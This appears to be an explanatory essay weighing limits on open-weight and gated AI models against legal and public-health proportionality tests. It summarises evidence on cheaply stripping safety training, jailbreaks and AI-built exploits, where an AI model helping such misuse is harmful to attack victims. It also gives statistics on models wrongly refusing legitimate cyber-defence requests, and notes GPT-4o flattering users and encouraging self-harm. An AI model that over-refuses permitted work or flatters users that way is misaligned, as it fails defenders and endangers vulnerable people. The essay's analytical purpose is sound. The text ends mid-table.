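# Proportionality of Limits on Open-Weight AI Models and Gated AI Access

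## What is being restricted, and what does proportionality ask?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the learned numbers that determine what it does. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Developers of closed models can also practise capability gating, which means offering a model but reserving some of its abilities for certain users or uses. These choices matter because some abilities of recent models can help a few people do great harm, for instance in computer crime or biology, and help many more do ordinary work. Companies choose many of the limits themselves, but governments can also impose limits by law or order.

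Courts in many countries use proportionality to judge limits on people's freedom. A judge checks that a limit has a legitimate aim, that it advances that aim, that no milder measure would serve it as well, and that the gain outweighs the burden. Public health ethicists use a similar list, and a company can apply the same reasoning to its own policies even where no court will review them.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet support restrictions on open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved. Open-weight models have since improved, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites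 an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail the best closed models by six months to a year.

### Weights, APIs and safeguards

Training produces the weights. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, split into small units called tokens, and a training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. NTIA notes that the model's architecture and the kind of data it learned from also affect performance. In practice, though, a person who has the weights, the usual software and a powerful enough computer needs nothing more from the developer.

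Users of a closed model reach it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests and receive answers, but they never hold the model's weights. Users of an open-weight model copy the weights and run the model on their own machines or on rented servers.

Holding the weights also lets a user change them. A common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, such as text in a language that the original training data lacked. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models. These methods typically take much less money and skill than training a model from scratch, which is a large part of why people value open weights.

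Safeguards include refusals, filters and monitoring. Developers train refusals into the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers. In monitoring, the company watches for misuse and closes accounts. Jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should block, can work on both open and closed models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* how open weights also let users who run a model at home leave the filters off and fine-tune the refusals away.

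Removing a model's safety training is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, another that needed roughly a hundred examples, and a third that found even harmless fine-tuning data weakened a model's safety training. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, but the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data or shut down the service. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers of open models can at best make this burdensome.

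### From no release to full release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, and most of the interesting policy choices lie between them.

| Form of access | What the user gets | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer see how people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, outside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted access | Answers, with some limits lifted for users whose identity or purpose the developer has checked | Yes | Yes |
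| General API or web access | Answers, with the same safeguards for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Weights for vetted researchers | A copy, under an agreement | Only if the researchers comply | Only as far as the researchers report |
| Open weights under a restrictive licence | A copy, for anyone who accepts the terms | No | No |
| Full release | Weights, training data and code | No | No |

A developer can also move along the scale over time through a staged release, opening access gradually so that problems can be found before the next stage. NTIA warns that serious research into a model's social effects can take weeks, months or even years, so a developer may learn little from a two-week stage. One family of models can sit at two points on the scale, as when a company publishes a base model and sells a closed product built on it. As a compromise, a licence can let anyone download a model on condition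 that they use it responsibly, but such licences are hard to enforce.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favoring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as favoring open ones. But OpenAI also released open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, in August 2025. When OpenAI tested them before release, the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons.

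*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach, with open release where it is safe and deferral where it is not. It ends with a rule: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." The rule is sensible guidance for an engineer but incomplete as a test for a government, because it considers the danger of release and not the loss to people who would have used the model well. The decision then depends almost entirely on how much risk "safely" permits.

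### What a developer gives up by publishing

The arguments in this debate depend mostly on two differences between published and unpublished weights. The developer cannot recall published weights or monitor what people do with them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate how a developer loses the ability to recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If it had developed a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

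Even so, a released model can be partly recalled, because it becomes much less accessible if the main platforms stop hosting it. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands, while small models can run almost anywhere. Takedowns probably hinder casual users more than a determined attacker who has already saved a copy. Some developers do not want to be able to recall their models. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

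A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and cut people off. Someone who runs a published model privately leaves no record with the developer, which helps hospitals and banks that must keep their data to themselves but also helps blackmailers. People also tend to modify and redistribute one another's versions of published models, often across borders, so it may be difficult to tell whose model was involved after some harm.

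The decision to publish weights is unusually important because a developer who withholds them today can still publish them next month, but cannot withdraw them once they are out. This is an argument for caution, but it applies to every future model, so taken alone it would support withholding all of them forever. People who go without a useful tool in the meantime also do not get that time back.

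It also creates a problem of evidence. NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models after release, so proof that a model was too dangerous to publish may come too late for a restriction to work. Anyone who wants to limit open weights therefore has to forecast the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A file published in one country is also soon available in the rest, and for that reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

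### One ability, many users

Finding software flaws is the clearest example of an ability that helps both defenders, who can repair the flaws, and attackers, who can use them to break in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that can find vulnerabilities, including previously unknown ones. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an agent built for security researchers, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

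Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a model to search code for flaws in a month. Ten want to break into something, and the other 9,990 maintain software, test systems for clients or study security. All of them paste in some code and ask what is wrong with it. If the developer removes the ability to keep it from the ten, the other 9,990 lose it too, while leaving it in place lets the ten use it.

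Whether the ban is proportionate depends on how much harm or good each person can do, as well as on how many people are on each side. One attacker who finds a hole in a hospital's records system can hurt thousands of people, and one maintainer who repairs widely used code protects everyone who runs it. The ten may also have other tools that work nearly as well, in which case the ban barely hinders them but heavily burdens the 9,990.

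Developers also cannot easily remove the offensive half of the ability and keep the defensive half. They have had some success in filtering dangerous biology out of training data, but Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, giving hacking and cyber defence as their example. Biology may also differ from software in the balance between attack and defence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may widen it, so an answer that is right for software flaws could be wrong for pathogens.

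### Mill on the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed this problem in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), using poisons as his example. His general principle is that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others, though a risk of such harm does not always justify restraint. If only murderers bought poison, he would ban it. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers would also restrict everyone else.

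Mill accepts a compulsory warning label on poisons, since no buyer can wish not to know that what they are buying is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate "in all cases", because it would make the article "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and quality, and the buyer's stated purpose. The register hardly hinders honest buyers but leaves a record of a poisoner's purchase. Mill calls such records "preappointed evidence", a phrase he takes from Jeremy Bentham, and compares them with the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for contracts.

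Mill objects only to requiring a medical certificate for every sale of poison. He would still allow prescriptions as one way to buy it, and a buyer without one might need to bring a witness.

Each of these rules has a rough counterpart in AI. Labels resemble the documentation that developers publish about a model's risks, and a register resembles an account system that records who asked for what. Requiring a certificate in all cases would resemble letting only approved professionals use an ability at all. Mill's argument therefore gives some support to gated access over open weights, because a register needs a seller who sees each sale, and a published model has no such seller. But a trail of evidence deters a poisoner who lives in the same town and has one victim in mind much more than it deters an attacker in another country, and it helps much less when the damage is too great to repair.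 A log of somebody's conversations with a model also reveals far more about that person than an entry in a chemist's book.

Mill was wary of prevention. He thought the power to prevent crime was much easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He opposed cutting the number of beer-houses to reduce drinking, since that would inconvenience everyone on account of the few who drink too much. He accepted licensing the people who ran them, which meant limiting the trade to people of good or vouched-for character and withdrawing licences where disorder kept recurring. He also wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who cannot pay it. A verification process for AI access that takes three weeks and requires a lawyer has the same effect on a student.

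### The four steps of the test

Mill judges particular rules, but courts needed a test they could apply to any rule. German judges developed one, starting with cases about the police. Prussian police had wide powers under a law code of 1794, which said nothing about proportion. In its Kreuzberg judgment of 14 June 1882, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police rule that capped the height of buildings to protect the view of a monument, because the police had power to avert dangers and a spoiled view was not a danger. The court later examined whether police measures went further than their purpose required. The jurist Fritz Fleiner famously expressed this idea by saying that the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons.

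After the Second World War, the principle of proportionality became part of German constitutional law. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy in a town only if the number of pharmacies per inhabitant was below a threshold. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rule because less restrictive rules could achieve its purpose. The judges also suspected, without saying so outright, that Bavaria wanted to protect existing pharmacists from competition, since a measure that fits its stated aim badly often has another aim. The same suspicion is relevant to AI, because a rule against open weights would protect firms that sell access to closed models, whether or not it protected the public.

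The best-known version of the steps comes from Canada. Canadian law once presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic intended to traffic in it, unless they proved otherwise. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to limit a right, but it rejected the presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug does not show an intention to sell it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, an official guide to the case law, sets out the test that developed from that judgment. Its steps, in the usual international terms, are these.

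**Legitimate aim.** The government must precisely name an aim that is "pressing and substantial". Judges distrust very abstract aims such as "making AI safe", which is too vague to test a measure against. They do not accept an aim that merely restates the measure, such as "keeping this model's weights private". A court could test a measure against a more specific aim, such as "preventing people without specialist skill from attacking power grids".

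**Suitability**, which Canadians call rational connection, requires that the measure help achieve the aim. The bar is low, since a reasonable belief that the limit may help is enough. A government can still fail this test, as it did in Oakes, and a ban on flaw-finding would risk failing it if the ten attackers could get the same help elsewhere without effort.

To assess **necessity**, or minimal impairment, judges compare the measure with milder ones that would also serve the aim. For flaw-finding, a court might consider request logs, identity checks, or a block that stops the model from writing a working attack but lets it point out the flaw. The government should give evidence for why it did not choose these options.

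In the balancing step, judges weigh the measure's benefits against its harms. The Department of Justice Canada notes that the three earlier steps all depend on the law's purpose, and that this is the only step where judges take full account of how badly the measure hurts people.

Balancing, the final step of the proportionality test, is the only step that can stop a total ban when a government sets an extreme aim. If the aim is to prevent all misuse of AI models' ability to find flaws, no milder measure, such as logging or identity checks, serves it as well as a ban, so the ban passes the necessity step. The more ambitious the aim, the more the case depends on balancing. Even so, the Supreme Court of Canada has only once found that a measure passed every other step and failed this one, in K.R.J., and the Court of Justice of the European Union often leaves the step out of its express reasoning.

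The government bears the burden of proof throughout, on the civil standard of more likely than not. Canadian courts want scientific evidence where it exists, but they may accept reason and logic where it is inconclusive or nobody could produce it. The government will often depend on reason and logic to justify limits on unreleased models.

### How much narrower must a limit be?

Courts agree that a government should not restrict more than it needs to, but they disagree about how closely to check. United States law contains both of the main answers, and the difference between them decides cases. Under strict scrutiny, the more demanding review, the government must choose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law need only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

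In Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989), New York City required performers at a park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician to keep the volume down. A lower court ruled against the city because less restrictive methods might have worked, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The majority wrote that such a rule "need not be the least restrictive or least intrusive means", as long as the city would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule. But a rule may not place a substantial part of its burden on speech that does not contribute to the problem. The Court contrasted the volume rule with a complete ban on handbills, which would block many harmless leaflets to prevent litter or fraud.

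The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much the choice of legal standard can matter. Texas required commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of their content was sexual and harmful to minors. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software on their children's devices. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the majority accepted that filtering software might work as well as age checks or better, but held that the state did not have to choose the least restrictive option. Justice Kagan, in dissent, wanted strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well have passed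 it.

Canada has moved between these positions. The Oakes judgment required a law to impair the right "as little as possible". According to *Section 1: Controlling the Oakes Analysis*, this strictness surprised many commentators because it matched a test that United States courts reserved for the worst violations. Later judges relaxed the requirement, and a government now has to show that its measure falls within a range of reasonable alternatives. It need not accept a less effective option, but it cannot reject a milder one just because that option would be slightly less effective than the government's own measure. The test is whether the milder option would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner".

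Three possible rules for the flaw-finding model are a ban for everyone, an identity check for everyone, and a log that staff review afterwards. If the log would catch or deter attackers about as well as the identity check, the identity check fails a least-restrictive-means standard, because the log burdens users less. The identity check probably survives the looser American standard, much as the Texas age check did. The total ban looks weak under either standard, since nearly all of its burden falls on the 9,990 people who are not attackers, as with the handbills.

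If the log instead stops only seven of the ten attackers that the identity check would stop, an American court applying the looser standard has even less reason to interfere. On a literal reading of "as well", the log is no longer a real alternative, so the identity check passes the stricter standard too. A Canadian court could still ask whether stopping seven of ten achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner. This comparison doesn't settle which test American courts would apply to model weights, or whether a limit on weights restricts speech at all.

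### The version from public health

Health officials were weighing freedom against protection long before AI developers had to. They quarantine people, trace their contacts and record their illnesses, and much of this never reaches a court. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for overriding values such as liberty or privacy for public health: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. They use "proportionality" for only one of these conditions, the one lawyers call balancing.

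Childress and colleagues argue that, if all else is equal, a programme that gives tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment takes priority over one that detains them until they are cured. They place the burden of moral proof on those who favour detention. Officials need good reasons to believe that coercion is necessary, but they often do not have to try the gentler policy first and see it fail. This matters for open weights, because trying the gentler policy first may mean releasing a model that nobody can take back.

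Applying the same conditions to HIV screening can give different results for different groups. Childress and colleagues rule out screening the whole society, whether voluntary or mandatory, but say mandatory screening of donated blood "is easily justified". In their view, early calls to make the test compulsory for pregnant women failed all five conditions, but the discovery that the drug zidovudine reduces transmission from mother to child is a reason to look at the question again. Limits on AI models may need similar review, since both the danger and the available alternatives can change within months.

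The list's five items may not all be distinct. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) argues that necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent, so naming both is redundant and has confused later discussion. Childress and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that least infringement may be a corollary of necessity, which would mean that a coercive measure must be necessary "in degree as well as in kind". That phrase is still useful for AI, because a developer may be right that it needs some kind of gate but wrong about the degree, if the gate covers too many abilities, excludes too many people or lasts too long.

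Public justification requires officials who infringe someone's liberty to explain why to the people affected, in terms those people could in principle accept. The courts' four steps do not include this condition. It is hard to meet in full for AI, because detailed evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon may itself help someone build one. The public will therefore sometimes have to rely on a summary, or on an outside body that has seen the full evidence.

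### Limits set by companies and limits set by governments

The legal tests bind governments. The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, restricts what the state may do, and the Canadian Charter likewise applies only where there is some government action. A company that declines to publish its weights or closes a customer's account does not ordinarily have to satisfy a proportionality test in court.

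A private company that restricts access to its model still has to give reasons. Childress and colleagues distinguish what a society does through its government from what people do collectively with private money. They write that private bodies often have more freedom because they need not justify themselves to the political public, but that they still owe people respect for their autonomy and privacy, and openness about conflicts of interest. That openness matters a good deal here because a company that keeps its best model closed for safety's sake also keeps the income from selling access to it. Its safety argument may be sound, but outsiders have reason to want the evidence.

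A refusal by one company also does less harm than a refusal by law, as long as the user can go elsewhere. If the few companies with the strongest models all adopt the same gate, a security researcher they turn away is hardly better off than if a law barred access. Open-weight models are often the alternative in such cases, so a government ban on them combined with private gates can do more harm than either does alone.

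When a government orders a company to withhold a model, or pressures it into agreeing, the state has imposed the limit and should have to defend it, even though the company carries it out. Mill held that a restriction on the sale of poisons is objectionable because it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. By the same reasoning, an order can wrong the people who wanted to use a model even if the company is content to obey it.

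## Do restrictions stop the few who would misuse a model?

Under the suitability step, a limit must help to achieve its aim. If the aim is fewer break-ins by people who use AI to find software flaws, limiting a model helps only if someone who would otherwise have broken in fails, gives up, takes longer or does less damage. The evidence therefore has to compare what attackers can do with and without the model.

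### Marginal risk

That difference is the marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* credits the concept to Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed a way of assessing open models in 2024. An assessor starts with one specific threat, such as phishing emails, and asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, and asks how hard the extra harm would be to defend against. Better-written phishing emails may add little harm if spam filters and login checks stop most attempts regardless of the writing.

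NTIA used the same comparison in 2024. It counted only the risks that widely available weights add to those of existing technologies, including closed models and smaller models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting weights "at this time", but the agency wanted the government to keep the option to restrict certain classes of model later, so its finding can't settle the question for the far more capable models of late 2026.

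The comparison is simple to state but hard to carry out. Two assessors can reach opposite conclusions about the same release if one compares it with a search engine and the other with the best existing open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still do not measure models against such baselines. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM family of open models.

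Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each increase looks acceptable. In a hypothetical case where each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases. Each of the ten developers could still truthfully claim to have added little.

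Whether to count the risk that one model adds or the total risk from all released models depends on the decision. A ban on an eleventh model cannot undo the release of the first ten, so a judge reviewing that ban should look at the risk the eleventh adds. A legislature writing a rule for all future releases can reasonably count the total, provided the rule would bind enough developers to stop the total from growing.

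### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models matters for limits on both. Gating a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open model matches them.

Several analyses have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability. He measured the lag as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score and the day the weights of an open model with that score became public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran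 its own cyber tests.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (United States, December 2026) | 175 days |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (China, June 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (China, August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

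AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's figure is for a newer model and is at the top of AISI's 2026 range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. All of these figures probably understate the companies' own lead, because companies often have strong models privately before they release them.

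AISI's 70 short tasks ranged from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The long attacks took place in simulated networks. One attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also lack the defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so a model that gets through one might still fail against a real bank.

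A lag in months can hide a large difference in what models can do. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could take over the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. A model that gets most of the way and then fails may be of very little use to somebody who wants to take over computers.

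That barrier lasted about a month. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, describing it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and had given access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, then found comparable abilities in GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). That difference is too small to show which model is better at this.

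Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in alarm about open ones. But CAISI published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic's and, as Fasano and colleagues report, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to gate in April, but not with the best closed models, since the strongest American models in the July test had taken over the target on about half of the flaws.

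### How quickly the safeguards come off

The refusals that developers train into open models are a minor obstacle to most misusers, because removing them now takes little time or money. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, describes a test in which reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused.

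The maker of the software they used told the newspaper that people had created more than 3,500 altered models with it and had downloaded such models 13 million times. These figures are his own and count downloads, not people. Many people who want a model that never refuses probably want it for fiction, medical questions or curiosity, so 13 million downloads could reflect a few dangerous users or many.

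Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of all of them, according to Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). GLM-5.2, a recent open model, refused none of the offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test.

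The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without those skills can then download. Somebody could also run a stripped model as a paid service, so customers wouldn't need the hardware either. Whether developers can build safeguards that withstand these efforts is an open engineering question.

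Closed models are not uniformly safe either. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, presents a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism, each a single question with no follow-up. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they opened with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind, so whether a model was open or closed did not predict how well its safeguards worked as shipped. The difference appeared in two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

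### Help with biology

Biological weapons are the main reason some people would accept strict limits, and the evidence about them is harder to interpret. OpenAI ran the best-known pre-release test of an open model on gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. The company tested the model as it planned to publish it, and also trained versions for misuse, as a determined attacker might, and compared them with other open and closed models.

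Bengio and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, the deliberately altered versions did not reach the threshold OpenAI itself set for high capability. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on the practical biology questions where the larger model came close to OpenAI's best closed one, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

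On the same test, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, open models that anyone could already download, performed comparably, so keeping gpt-oss private would have denied an attacker very little that week. The questions also measured only a model's knowledge. A beginner with good answers still has to obtain materials, handle them without contamination and notice when something has gone wrong, and a written test cannot show how much a model helps with these tasks.

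Companies have often acted without knowing how much their models would help someone misuse them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged a similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources. That month David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a government that requires tests to show a model is safe before its release could not approve any model.

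Tech Against Terrorism did try to measure what models add beyond a search engine. Its staff collected what a competent person could find on the web for the same requests in a comparable time, then graded what the models added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on. This is worrying, but "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model gave about 90 answers, and the best example in the article concerns explosives, a much easier problem than a pathogen.

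### Recorded misuse

Actual cases would be better evidence than tests if the record of them were complete. *Guardrails Under Test* refers to a tracker of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. They show that violent people use AI, but not how many of the plots or attacks would have failed without it, and some attackers might have found the same help elsewhere. Some researchers in the same journal have argued that AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they can do.

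On computer crime, Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses, which found that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. Companies can observe misuse only of the models they serve, so the public record will tend to contain more misuse of closed models than of open ones, whatever the real proportions are.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does weaken the claim that such a release brings immediate disaster. But investigators usually cannot tell which model an attacker used on a private machine, and a month is a short time for a criminal group to adopt a tool, attack someone and get caught.

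Experiments suggest that AI models can build working cyberattacks, even if such attacks have yet to appear in practice. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that worked against six recent versions of the browser and could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page.

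### When the misuser can go elsewhere

Restricting a model does not prevent misuse when the people who would misuse it can switch to an equally good one. Economists call this kind of switch substitution.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a certain kind of company with the best closed model, 25% with the best open model and 10% with no AI. Taking away the closed model lowers the attacker's chance by only 5 points, because the attacker can switch to the open one. A press release about the danger would probably compare the closed model with no AI, a difference of 20 points. If ten attackers each try once a month, the restriction prevents an average of one break-in every two months. Once an open model reaches 30%, the restriction prevents none.

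To get the full 20 points, a government would have to remove every model of that ability, including open ones that people have already copied, which no government can do alone. Chinese companies make the strongest open models. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon Ergo, trailed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months in December 2026. If the United States had banned the release of Ergo's weights to prevent misuse, attackers could have downloaded the stronger Kimi model instead. Such a ban would have had trouble passing even the suitability test, which is easy to meet, unless Ergo had some dangerous ability that its general score did not reflect.

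The opposite holds for a model that is ahead of all others. When Anthropic gated Mythos Preview in April, no open model could do the same work, so an attacker who wanted that ability had no obvious alternative. Tse and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want the most intensive testing for open models that would exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below.

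Misusers also differ in how easily they can switch to another model. A criminal group with programmers can run an open model and remove its safeguards. A government's hackers may have their own models, or may try to steal the weights of a closed one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the best-resourced attackers. An angry teenager with a chatbot account has fewer options and may not look for a second model after the first one refuses. Restricting access therefore probably stops a larger share of impulsive, unskilled misusers than of patient, skilled ones. How much this helps depends on the kind of misuse. In biology, many people fear what an unskilled person could do with a very capable model, while in computer crime, skilled groups already do much of the damage.

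### What delay and cost can achieve

A restriction that only postpones misuse can still be suitable if somebody uses the time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. Anthropic's restricted release was meant to create such a window. Fasano and colleagues write that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Z.AI did something similar on a smaller scale with GLM-5.3, first letting vetted security partners examine the model, then opening wider access through an API, and finally publishing the weights.

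Finding a flaw protects no one until users install the fix. In the Firefox experiment, publishing a fix before delivering it showed the model where to look. A few months' delay helps much more for a browser that updates itself in days than for hospital equipment that engineers service once a year. For biology, useful preparations include screening of synthetic DNA orders, better outbreak detection and vaccine stockpiles. Some of these take years to build, so a six-month delay helps little unless the work has already begun.

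A restriction can also make misuse harder by forcing an attacker to switch models, which takes skill, time and hardware, but money is rarely the obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who switches from Claude to either open model therefore pays less, although the open model may get less far.

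## What do restrictions cost legitimate users?

Honest users can also switch models when one refuses their request, but they are often less free to do so than an attacker. A security team may be allowed to send its logs to only one approved supplier, and a student may not know which other model would help. Researchers have begun to measure how limits burden such people, mostly by counting false refusals, in which a model or its filter refuses a legitimate request.

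### Refusals to people defending networks

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 single-turn requests for help that contestants had sent to language models, and the answers of three models from 2024. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to". Flat refusals, polite deflections and uselessly vague answers all counted as refusals.

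By this measure the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rates differed much more by task than by model.

| Task | What the defender is doing | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Changing settings so that a computer is harder to break into | 43.8% |
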